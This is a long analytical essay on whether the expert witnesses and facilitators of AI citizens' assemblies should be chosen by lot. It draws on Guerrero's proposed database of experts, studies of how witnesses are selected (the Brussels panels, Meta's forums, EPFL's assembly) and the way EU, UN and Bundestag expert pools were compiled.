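# Choosing the experts and facilitators of AI citizens' assemblies by lot

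## AI mini-publics and the proposal to draw their experts by lot

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A large one is usually called a citizens' assembly. Governments, universities and campaigners have begun to use or propose mini-publics for questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Whoever commissions or runs the event normally picks the experts who brief the members and the facilitators who lead their discussions, rather than drawing them by lot.

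One proposal would also choose the assembly's experts and facilitators by lot. It is motivated by concern about company influence, since many of the people who understand AI systems best work for the companies that build them. A lottery could keep an interested party from hand-picking the speakers, but that party could still influence who goes on the list from which names are drawn, which is an earlier and less visible step.

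### How a mini-public works

Citizens' assemblies usually have 35 to 150 members, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes these assemblies and counts more than 600 so far. Organisers typically invite people at random, then hold a stratified draw among those who accept, with a separate lottery for each group's fixed number of places. If women over 65 make up a tenth of the population, ten of a hundred seats go to women drawn from that group. Common criteria are age, gender, location and socio-economic background. Most people decline the invitation, so the members match the population better on these criteria than on unmeasured traits such as interest in politics.

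The work then usually follows a similar order. Members read briefing papers, hear presentations and question the speakers. After each presentation they may break into small groups to sort out what they have understood. Companies, campaign groups and other affected parties also get a hearing, sometimes in a separate stage, as in the outline in the forum post *Could randomly choosing people to serve as representatives lead to better government?* Members then discuss the issue, partly at small tables and partly as a full group, and settle their recommendations, often by a vote. In the deliberative poll, a variant associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, members instead answer a survey before and after the briefing and discussion, and the public learns how their answers changed, as the philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021) describes in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*.

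The organiser, expert witnesses and facilitators do much to shape a mini-public, though they are not among its members. The organiser is the government, company, university or contractor that commissions or runs it. An expert witness is someone the organiser invites to inform the members, either as a specialist or as an advocate of a position. A facilitator runs the discussion, either among all the members or at one small table, and should be neutral on the issue.

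An outside interest can influence a citizens' assembly through its experts and facilitators, even when nobody has bribed or lobbied the members. Capture occurs when an interest steers the public procedure that is supposed to judge or regulate it. Guerrero defines elected officials as captured when they use their position to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of good or responsive policy. Some do this knowingly, but Guerrero suspects that capture is more pernicious and harder to detect when officials sincerely come to believe that the policies the powerful prefer are the best ones. Officials can come to believe this by paying selective attention to experts, and the expert hearings then lend the result "a veneer of epistemic respectability".

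An invented case shows how the same thing could happen to a fairly drawn assembly. A government wants to know whether AI developers should have to pass an outside safety test before they release a new model. It hires a contractor, who draws a hundred members fairly but invites eight expert witnesses from among its own acquaintances. Six of them have a developer tie, meaning a job, grant, shareholding, contract or other material link to an AI company. All six are honest and well informed, but they treat testing mainly as a matter of cost and delay. The other two, both critics, speak late on the second afternoon. The facilitators hand out a sheet of four options to rank, all of them voluntary codes, and when a member asks about a legal duty, they record the question as out of scope. The assembly recommends a voluntary code, and an auditor who checked how its members were drawn would find nothing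 wrong.

### What AI mini-publics decide

Some of the questions concern regulation and public policy. AI was one of several topics for a European Commission panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens, which delivered 23 recommendations after a three-month process, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Other questions concern the AI systems themselves and the values they should follow, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or how it should handle a moral issue on which its users disagree. Rose (2026), who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that public concern should shape the development of AI as well as its regulation.

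Even on questions of value, where members can consult their own convictions, they depend on expert witnesses to learn what a developer can make a system do, what a given rule would cost, and which rules have conflicted in practice. A witness who says that some behaviour is technically impossible rules out an option, and few members will know enough to object.

Several groups want to make such bodies permanent or international. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In the UK, a 2026 University of Edinburgh report called for a standing, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* traces the recommendation to a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, academia,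 civic society and the wider public. That event was a stakeholder assembly, not a body of randomly selected citizens like the one it recommended. The Edinburgh institute also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

### Guerrero's database of experts

Guerrero, who teaches at Rutgers University, has done the most to work out how a lottery for experts might run. He did so as part of a far more radical plan, set out in his book *Lottocracy: Democracy Without Elections* (2024), to replace elected legislatures with bodies drawn by lot. Greene's (2026) review of the book, also titled *Lottocracy*, outlines twenty such bodies, each with 450 members and one area of policy. Members make law on a subject they arrive with no special knowledge of, so a great deal depends on who teaches them.

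The core of his answer is older than the book. Guerrero (2017), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, took up the general problem of how a person who knows little about a subject can reasonably rely on someone who knows a lot. He went through the usual aids and found each of them wanting:

- Disclosure of interests is necessary but far from sufficient, because almost every expert has some interest to disclose, if only in making a name.
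- Track records would help more, but they are often missing, or a layperson cannot read them.
- Credentials show at best that someone is an expert and reveal little about honesty. Some industries have even set up their own "peer-reviewed" journals to dress up the people who push their line.

Guerrero's remedy was a "Database of Experts" in which anyone who wished to testify before a legal or political body would register. Each expert would have a file containing credentials, work experience, a record of successes and failures, and any evidence about integrity, such as faked data or a habit of giving opinions for hire. Experts, users and institutions could all submit entries. Someone would screen these for accuracy, and other people could mark them as contested or attested. He left open how high the bar for entry should be. If it were low, a listing would mean little and the file would matter.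 A group of experts could instead set a high bar, but this raises the hard question of who belongs in that group.

Guerrero acknowledged that a database alone does nothing to ensure that an expert means to tell the truth. He therefore suggested choosing at random among the listed experts who met the requirements of field, credentials and record, which would help to prevent "cherry picking". A random draw stops the person who calls the witnesses from selecting experts with a convenient bias, though it does not make any expert more honest. Guerrero conceded that it achieves little where all the experts in a field share a bias. This matters for AI, where a handful of firms may pay a large share of the people in the field.

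In his 2021 article, Guerrero separated two decisions that organisers tend to combine. One process would determine who counts as an expert, based on degrees, professional experience, publications or lived experience. Another would determine which of the qualified people get to speak, and a lottery can make only this second decision. In a 2023 podcast from the University of Virginia's law school (UVA Law), he described the database and the random choice as one possible method among several, to try out and then modify after watching where capture might occur.

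According to a review in the Boston Review, the book adds a "Learning Phase Structural Assembly" of veteran members to oversee the selection of speakers. Experts might be drawn at random from a database, while advocates and stakeholders might earn speaking time through signatures and endorsements from organised groups. The reviewer was not persuaded that this oversight is enough, partly because the experts themselves might be captured.

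Two features of this design would make it hard to use in an AI mini-public. First, the lottery covers experts but not advocates, and in AI the two are hard to tell apart. A company's head of safety research could plausibly enter as either, and a firm whose candidate was not drawn as an expert could still send the same person as a stakeholder. Second, the oversight assembly needs veterans of earlier assemblies, and a mini-public that meets for a few weekends and then dissolves has none. A standing assembly of the kind proposed in Edinburgh could supply them. Bogotá offers a partial precedent. According to DemocracyNext's guide, 18 of the 60 members of the city's second citizens' assembly had sat in the first, and 25 of the 70 members of the third had sat in the second. Those members carried over for continuity, and the guide does not mention any role for them in choosing experts.

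Guerrero's legislators would also have protections that members of a mini-public usually lack. In the 2021 version, they serve for three years on a very large salary, which they keep only if they avoid prohibited contact with interested parties and accept monitoring. Guerrero himself has expressed doubts about one-off citizens' assemblies, on a blog about selection by lot (*Alexander Guerrero's new book*, 2024). His case for the whole system therefore doesn't guarantee that the expert lottery would work if an organiser adopted it alone.

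In *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2024), the political philosopher Annabelle Lever raised the more basic objection that Guerrero had not explained how the experts would be selected, who would select them, or how much weight members should give to their opinions. Lever draws on Guerrero's 2014 article and two pieces from 2021. The objection about the method of selection is only partly fair, since Guerrero's 2017 chapter had already sketched a random draw. The objection about who selects the experts is fair, because that chapter assigned the database to "some neutral entity" without saying where to find one. The veterans' assembly in the book is a partial reply.

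The question of weight is the hardest of the three. Members still have to decide whether to defer to the experts, and what to do when the experts disagree. A lottery helps a little, because a random sample shows how opinion in a field divides, which lets members tell an outlier from the mainstream. But Guerrero had in mind a sample of a hundred, and a mini-public that hears eight witnesses cannot learn much this way. If one specialist in five dissents from the majority view, a draw of eight from a large pool will contain no dissenter about one time in six.

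### Three versions of the proposal

Guerrero's scheme is a lottery from a vetted pool. The pool is the list of people eligible to be drawn as experts or facilitators, and the pool compiler is the person or body that decides who is on it. Vetting means checking candidates for competence and conflicts of interest before they join the pool. In the invented case above, the contractor would draw its eight witnesses from, say, eighty vetted specialists, and could no longer invite its acquaintances at will. But the mix of views would still depend on the mix in the pool. If sixty of the eighty specialists had developer ties, the draw would on average produce six such witnesses out of eight, as many as the contractor chose by hand.

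Drawing lots from a balanced pool deals with that problem by having opposing sides each nominate a fixed share of the pool. Developers might put forward forty people and critics of the industry another forty, and a stratified draw would then take four from each. Someone has to set the proportions openly and in advance, and chance decides only which individuals speak. This suits a dispute with two recognisable sides, such as the one over compulsory safety tests. It suits the question of an AI system's values much less well, because nobody can say in advance how many sides there are or who is entitled to nominate for them. Greene objects that lottocracy shuts out the organised opposition that John Stuart Mill thought good for government. Greene is not discussing experts, but nomination by rival camps would restore some of that opposition.

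In the most modest version, the organiser still picks the witnesses and facilitators, and a lottery decides only which table each of them goes to. The organiser then cannot send its most persuasive witness to the most doubtful table. The line-up stays the same, so in the invented case the members would still hear from six people with developer ties. Random assignment can also help show whether a facilitator influences the outcome. If chance alone determined which table got which facilitator, and one facilitator's tables kept reaching the same conclusion, the facilitator would be a likely cause.

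No AI mini-public is known to have drawn its expert witnesses or facilitators by lot. *Choosing Expert Speakers* (Carson and Schecter, 2017), a note from an Australian foundation with long experience of citizens' juries, doesn't mention the idea either. It lists steering committees, stakeholders and the members themselves as alternatives to selection by decision makers. This doesn't prove that no organiser has held a lottery, because organisers publish little about how they find their experts. The Loop's *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* says there is "no transparency" in the process, and *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022), which reviewed 23 mini-publics, recommends open reporting as good practice. Still, an organiser who had held a lottery would have had good reason to publicise it.

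## How experts are chosen now, and how much the choice matters

Expert witnesses for a mini-public are usually chosen through a chain of appointments. The commissioning body sets the question and hires a contractor. Either the body or the contractor then forms an advisory group, often called an oversight panel or stewarding board, which is supposed to keep the process fair. That group, or a smaller evidence group under it, decides what the mini-public's members need to hear about and who might speak on each topic. Some organisers also take on an expert lead, a specialist who helps plan the evidence. Staff then invite the speakers and look for substitutes when people decline.

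### What organisers disclose

Outsiders can rarely follow this chain. Roberts et al. counted 476 expert witnesses in the 23 UK climate mini-publics they reviewed in 2022. In 19 of the 23 final reports, the organisers stated who was responsible for finding witnesses, usually the advisory group. In the other four, they did not explain how witnesses were selected. None of the reports gave a detailed account of the selection criteria or how they were applied. In one typical case, the organisers wrote only that members of the oversight panel had chosen the speakers.

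The organisers of Scotland's Climate Assembly explained the most about how they chose speakers. They described how they decided which topics and positions speakers should cover, but not how they found a person for each. Members of their evidence group identified the witnesses, helped to design the assembly, gave evidence themselves and commented on the assembly's draft recommendations. A company that wanted to influence such an assembly would therefore gain more from one seat in that group than from a speaking slot. Yet Roberts et al. found no clear account, for any of the 23 mini-publics, of how people joined the groups that chose the witnesses.

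The review gives some reassurance. Only 45 of the 476 witnesses (9.4 per cent) appeared at more than one mini-public, and only three, all academic researchers, appeared at five or six. So organisers were not repeatedly calling on the same small circle, although they may have been calling on the same kinds of people. All but one of the mini-publics published the witnesses' names and affiliations. An affiliation shows who employs a witness, but it would not reveal a research grant or a shareholding, the ties an AI company could most easily have with an academic.

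### Who accepts an invitation

Who gives evidence depends on whom the organiser invites and on who accepts. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied this in three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, with 47 members in all, which met in Scotland in the autumn and winter of 2013–14. The juries were held in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh, which had a proposed one, and Aberfeldy, which had an existing one. Each jury heard five witnesses on the first of two Saturdays: one neutral speaker to give the background, two in favour and two against.

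The project's stewarding board drew up the list of candidates, and the organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. One of the seven was a board member who stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. Two-thirds of the candidates declined for lack of time, and half of those cited family or caring duties. The organisers invited several women, but none could attend. A Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people to get seven witnesses. At the Scottish rate, an organiser seeking eight witnesses would need to approach about 29 people.

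Experts who accept an invitation are unlikely to be typical of those invited. The wind farm project covered expenses but paid no fees, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that people with strong views or a strong interest are more willing to give up a Saturday. All three witnesses who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. The same would probably happen with AI assemblies. A developer's policy staff can count an appearance as part of the job, whereas a university researcher or a campaign group volunteer may have to do it unpaid in their own time. Choosing whom to invite by lot would not make it easier for them to accept.

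Jurors found the "neutral" introductory witness helpful, but some of them questioned his neutrality, as did other witnesses. When Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses, each worried about bias in the others and thought their own evidence was sound and their opponents' evidence poor. Several showed no sign of recognising that they might be biased themselves.

Choosing the witnesses also determines most of the content. The organisers asked the witnesses to send their slides in advance, and none did. Once a speaker has accepted, the organiser mainly controls the speaking order and time limits, and even these can bias a hearing. Roberts and colleagues compared the juries with nine other projects, including a 2007 climate summit in London held to inform the government's own climate policy. There, 152 members of the public heard speakers from government, business, trade unions,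 a consumer body and academia. Government had 20 minutes and the others had five, and nobody presented an opposing argument.

### Two panels on digital technology in Brussels

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) looks much more closely at expert selection in mini-publics on AI and related technologies. Petit and Oleart attended every session of a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023 and a Belgian panel on AI in 2024. They took field notes, interviewed organisers, talked to facilitators and members, and sorted the experts by sector. They use "citizenwashing" to mean making a show of acting on behalf of a representative group of people without seriously intending to consider what those people say. They argue that both panels built support for existing EU policy, and that this policy reflected the interests of large technology companies.

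The Commission's panel brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the immersive digital environments that companies were then promoting as "the metaverse". Before the Commission chose this topic, Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run both panels, had lobbied it for a panel on technology. The members had to say what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", a question that presupposed that someone should develop them.

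A Knowledge Committee of experts helped frame the subject and answered members' questions. Across the whole panel, Commission staff provided the most expert input, followed by academics and researchers, who were closely followed by corporate representatives and IT consultants. Members learned little about these people's interests. One speaker was the Renault director responsible for the carmaker's "industrial metaverse". The organisers also played a three-minute promotional video from Renault about its use of virtual worlds in manufacturing, without pointing out that it was promotional or offering a critical view alongside it.

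Members also had trouble getting plain information. On the first weekend, the Knowledge Committee answered their questions only briefly at the end, after the groups had recorded their preliminary work. An improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions alongside the experts. On the last weekend, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. One mentioned penalties for companies, and one mentioned binding legislation.

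Belgium held its panel while it was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU law. Sixty Belgians met for three weekends between February and April 2024, shortly after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Members saw demonstrations of 15 kinds of AI application and received a list of books, films and television series instead of initial briefing papers. The list included a book by the president of Microsoft and another by the head of its AI division.

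More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research and academia, consulting, and what Petit and Oleart call market-driven fields. The researchers noted that there were no critical experts from civil society, such as specialists in data rights, labour or digital justice, and no trade unions or public-interest campaigners. Such critics were not hard to find, since the digital rights network EDRi, for example, was publicly arguing at the time that the AI Act did too little for human rights.

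After a talk on AI and defence, a member remarked that speakers had often mentioned the war in Ukraine but had left out Israel's actions against the Palestinians. The moderator interrupted before the member had finished and turned to someone else. The expert later briefly acknowledged that Israel was using AI in that conflict. The choice of experts did not cause this interruption, so choosing them by lot would not have prevented it.

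The organisers also changed the experts before the last session. They said they were concerned about how much members had criticised AI in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. According to Petit and Oleart, no expert had made a head-on critique of AI. This is the most telling evidence in the study because it shows that the organisers chose speakers in response to members' opinions, which they judged to be leaning too far one way. The speakers at the last session also gave feedback on members' work just before members voted on it. A draw that fixed the whole line-up before the first weekend would have prevented the change of experts.

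It is much less certain that any of this altered the panels' conclusions. The study is interpretive, and the researchers acknowledge some subjectivity, which they tried to limit by comparing independent notes and checking each other's readings. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. They rank or list the experts' sectors but give no count for each. Most importantly, they had no comparison group and did not survey members' opinions before and after the hearings, so the sixty Belgians might have asked for more private investment in AI even without meeting any consultants.

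The argument about company influence also depends on an inference. Petit and Oleart hold that technology companies shaped EU policy, observe that the panels' conclusions matched that policy, and conclude that the panels reproduced the companies' interests. They accept that agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself. But the conclusions could also have matched because members sincerely found the policy sensible, or because the question left them little room to reject it. The Commission itself was the largest source of expert input in 2023, so the evidence from that panel points first to the Commission's influence and only indirectly to industry's.

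### Forums that AI developers sponsor

Companies were guests at the Brussels panels, but developers also sponsor forums of their own. Meta has run a series of them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. In one, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) write in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that a "distinguished Advisory Committee" vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. In describing the forum's design, they do not name the committee's members or the experts, or say who appointed the committee.

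The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, says it designed and ran the forum under Meta's sponsorship and developed the educational materials. The experts came largely from a committee of unnamed people, who also checked the consultancy's briefings. The forum did have some safeguards. Members weighed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and the small groups decided which questions to put to panels of competing experts. Software moderated those groups, so no facilitator could steer them in person, although somebody still had to write the agenda the software followed.

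Meta held another forum in October 2024, with nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The public summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), covers the questions, the countries and the control group but does not mention experts.

By November 2025 a group of companies had taken over the sponsor's role. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India. The organisers disclosed more this time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions among the reviewers of the briefings. Some of the reviewers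 also sat on the expert panels, but the lab did not say which ones or who chose them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the results but does not mention the experts.

The Collective Intelligence Project shows how hard it can be to separate the roles. In an earlier announcement of the forum, the Stanford lab described the project as an adviser to the group of companies, and it then helped to vet the materials. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts that the project had also worked with the AI company Anthropic to gather 1,000 people to draft principles for AI. This does not suggest bad faith, since few organisations know both AI and public deliberation well. But anyone who compiled a pool of experts would have to decide whether such a partnership counts as a developer tie, and a strict answer might exclude some of the best-qualified people.

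The companies were open about their own interest. The same announcement lists better "product market fit" among the expected benefits, along with greater user trust and progress on industry standards. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A company can reasonably ask its customers these questions, but they presuppose that the technology is coming, as did those in the Commission's panel on virtual worlds. A critic of that assumption would have struggled to get on the programme, however the organisers chose the speakers.

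### The Swiss assembly of 2025

A university can have a stake in AI too. In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. Forty people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed the process and led the discussions. The AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, funded the assembly.

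The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) discloses more about its speakers than Meta's partners did in 2023. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, gave the introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members also heard Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ and two national politicians, one from a centre party and one from the Greens. The organisers state that neutrality guided their choice of content, but they do not explain who chose the speakers. They list Salathé among the people who organised and supported the assembly, so the main expert witness belonged to the body that ran the event.

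In an exit survey completed by 39 of the 40 members, respondents rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11 on average. The high score shows that they trusted the team, which has some value, but people who have heard only one introduction to a subject cannot easily tell what it left out. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, a statistically significant change. One of their 20 proposals called for lasting public funding for AI research and development, and named as example recipients EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build.

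Members may have made that proposal, which favours the organiser, simply because they already had a good opinion of universities. Before the assembly, the AI Center surveyed 734 residents of the region. Some 57 per cent had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members also made proposals that AI companies would dislike, including a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. If the speakers did influence the assembly, they did not make it uncritical of industry.

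### How far witnesses move opinions

These concerns matter only if different witnesses would lead members to different conclusions. Roberts and colleagues, citing a 2003 paper by Goodin and Niemeyer and later research, write that information has the greatest influence on the opinions of a mini-public's members. If so, the hearings may influence members more than the discussion that follows, and whoever controls the hearings has a good deal of power. But "information" includes handbooks and briefing papers as well as testimony. Members could also learn a great deal from the hearings and still reach the same view whichever competent witnesses they heard.

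Members of the Scottish wind farm juries seem to have weighed testimony rather than simply deferred to it. They returned to the witnesses' claims in later discussions and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. Their questions were mostly about facts, and several witnesses had not expected such a demanding and adversarial session. However, four of the seven witnesses doubted how much the jurors had been able to learn. Some feared that charisma would count for too much, and one thought it unfair to put voluntary groups up against industry representatives with "slick presentations". The evidence for the more hopeful picture comes largely from the project's own researchers, and it shows how jurors behaved but not how much any one witness changed their minds.

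To separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion, an organiser has to survey members between the two. In South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, the organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and once more after a three-day deliberative session. The difference between the first two surveys is an estimate of the information's effect, although news coverage could also have contributed. The design cannot show how much the choice of speakers mattered, because there was no second panel with different speakers.

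*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives reason for caution about trying to fill that gap by testing different sets of witnesses on artificial citizens. The study used language models to build 498 agents from the Korean panel's first survey, gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions later changed, so an organiser would have little reason to trust a comparison of witnesses based on them.

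Unlike the Brussels panels and the Swiss assembly, Meta's 2023 forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without attending. Comparing them with the attendees can show whether the weekend as a whole, rather than events in the news, changed opinions, but not which part of the weekend did so. Among those who attended, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain, according to Chang and colleagues. In a Stanford press release, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, took the shift as a sign of the value of informed discussion. A sceptic might call it successful promotion. The other answers fit neither description perfectly, as agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States.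 A fairly balanced panel might make members both more positive about AI and more aware of a fault like this one.

The forum's influence has since spread beyond Meta. *DeliberationBench* (2026) assesses AI models by how closely their influence on users' views resembles the changes of opinion in four large American deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's forum. If the experts in 2023 leaned to one side, that lean is now part of the benchmark's standard, including when someone uses it to assess Meta's own models.

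The organisers of Stanford's polls already assign members to small groups at random. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses data from three of these polls, including Meta's 2023 forum, to study how members influence one another. Groups that ran in parallel followed identical agendas, so the differences between them can reveal something about the influence of fellow members, but much less about the experts.

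An organiser could adapt this design by randomly assigning members to different witnesses. Suppose Stanford had split its 393 American participants in half at random, given both groups the same briefing and put them before different panels of experts. If about half of each group ended with a positive view of AI, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 10 percentage points, more than twice the 4.6-point rise among the American participants. With all 1,545 participants in the four countries, the margin would be about 5 points, but in an assembly of 40 people, split into two groups of 20, it would be about 31. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow these margins, while they would widen if people in the same group tended to change their views together. The members' votes in a single citizens' assembly therefore can't reveal a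 biased panel unless the effect is very large, so anyone who wants to judge the panel has to examine how the organiser chose the experts.

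## Compiling the pool: nomination, vetting and balance

Before anyone can draw lots, the pool compiler has to decide what kinds of expert the mini-public needs, collect names, check candidates' competence, record their interests, sort them into sides if the pool is to be balanced, and publish the list. The organiser or its contractor would probably make most of these decisions, as they do now when they choose speakers by hand.

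Three existing bodies show how a pool of experts might be compiled, although none drew its experts by lot. The European Commission has recruited 60 people to a scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The UN has a panel of 40 that writes an annual scientific report on AI. In 2023 the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, set up a citizens' assembly on nutrition. Its organisers compiled a pool of speakers with help from advisers named by the political parties.

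### Deciding what the members need to know

Whoever lists the relevant fields can exclude a whole point of view without rejecting any candidate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the EU's scientific panel on AI to include experts on fundamental rights, equality and the sectors that use AI. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) was narrower. It sought people to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and listed eight areas of expertise, including model evaluation, cyber attacks and the measurement of computing power. It covered rights and economic effects mainly as risks or impacts to assess.

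That list suited the panel's job, and it would suit a mini-public on compulsory safety tests. For a mini-public on AI at work, it would leave out employment lawyers and trade unionists, and no later step would add them. A developer could object too, because an organiser who recruits specialists in AI's risks will find few who study its benefits.

The Bundestag's *Detailkonzept* (2023), the plan for running the German assembly, let the organisers add experts during the process if the discussion required it or the members asked. This gave members some say over what they learned. But organisers who can add experts at any time can also change the line-up because members have become too critical, as the organisers in Belgium did. Allowing additions only at the members' request would reduce that risk.

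### Four ways to collect names

An open call allows applications from people the organiser has never heard of. The UN's call for members of its scientific panel ran for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the 40 places, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

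The United States voted against the panel and complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose it, according to the Inquirer. It had another reason to object, since it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate. But in its own account, the UN gives the criteria without explaining how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40. A lottery among everyone who met a published standard would have removed much of the reviewers' discretion.

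Open calls also favour people who watch for them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted who answered government requests for comment on AI in three countries, and business outnumbered organised civil society by at least two to one in each. In Australia, companies and trade associations sent 136 of the 447 published submissions, and non-profits and charities sent 65. In the United States the figures were 39 and 17 out of 326, with individuals sending most of the rest. In Colombia, 18 of the 73 respondents came from the private sector and three from civil society. Commenting on a policy isn't the same as applying to be an expert, so these figures are only a hint of who would apply.

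Universities and professional bodies can judge competence better than most organisers, and they can put forward specialists who would never answer an open call. But they also have their own interests. A university that depends on company grants has a reason to nominate the people who win them, and a head of department may think of senior colleagues first. In the Swiss assembly of 2025, the university centre that ran the event also supplied the main speaker. For a pool of eighty names, asking forty institutions for two each would spread this influence more widely than relying on two institutions, though the compiler would still choose which institutions to ask.

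When opposing sides nominate, nobody has to find a neutral person to vouch for the candidates, and each side knows who argues its case well. But a side may prefer a persuasive speaker to a knowledgeable one, so the compiler still has to check competence. The sides also differ in what they can afford. A trade association could fill forty places with its members' paid staff, while campaign groups that had to find forty volunteers might leave places empty or fill them with weaker candidates.

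In Germany, political parties nominated advisers rather than speakers. The Bundestag's *Einsetzung eines Bürgerrates „Ernährung im Wandel“* (2023), the motion to set up the 160-member assembly, provided for twelve advisers from recognised universities and research institutes. The party groups were to name them by consensus if possible. Otherwise, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats would name three each, the Greens and the Free Democrats two each, and the AfD and the Left one each. Under that fallback, the three parties then in government would have named seven of the twelve. The advisers' tasks included helping the contractor compile the pool of experts and checking that it was balanced.

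Melanie Speck, one of the advisers, said in an interview with Ernährungs Umschau, *Die Bevölkerung ist um einiges progressiver als von der Politik unterstellt* (2024), that the parties chose from a list of people who met academic criteria, such as holding a professorship and having published research. The advisers did not know which party had named them, so they could not easily favour it in return. Speck also said that the board reflected the sizes of the party groups, which suggests that the parties used the fixed shares or something close to them. The Bundestag's *Mitgliederliste* (2023) has only eleven names for the twelve seats. Ten of the eleven later signed a joint statement in *Gelungenes Experiment* (Biesalski, Ellrott and colleagues), saying that to their knowledge the parties had neither contacted them nor influenced their positions.

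Sack, Freier and colleagues (2024) report in *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation* that the assembly's members, its organisers and the official evaluators all found the advisers' expertise sound and helpful. These assessments concern competence and don't show whether the parties' choices biased the pool. The advisers suggested that parliament adopt written standards for choosing outside speakers.

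The main advantage of this method is that election results set each party's weight, so the organiser doesn't have to. It works best where the parties disagree about the subject. If they all favoured investment in AI and light rules, their nominees might include no critic of either.

As a further check, the Bundestag allowed business and civil society associations to comment on the make-up of the pool at an open hearing before the assembly began. The organiser of an AI assembly could do the same, which would let outsiders object while there was still time to change the list. It would also give companies a chance to press for a critic to be removed.

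### Checking competence

A compiler can bias the pool through its definition of competence, even without considering anyone's opinions. Applicants to the EU panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. That standard favours established researchers and would exclude a warehouse worker who knows from experience how scheduling software affects people. The organisers of the German assembly allowed such "everyday experts" alongside scientists.

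The UN interpreted expertise more broadly than the EU. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is one of the panel's two chairs, and another member, Sonia Livingstone, specialises in children's rights online. The UN also weighed geography, gender and government nominations, which gave its reviewers more ways to justify choosing one qualified person over another.

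The German organisers looked for speakers who could explain things in plain language. This skill matters a great deal to members but is hard to measure, and compilers may find people they agree with easier to understand. One remedy would be for two people to score each candidate separately against written criteria, without seeing who employs the candidate.

### What counts as a developer tie

The EU bars people from its panel for a narrow set of ties but requires them to disclose a much broader set. Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one when they apply or during their two-year term, so a person who left an AI company the week before applying would not be barred.

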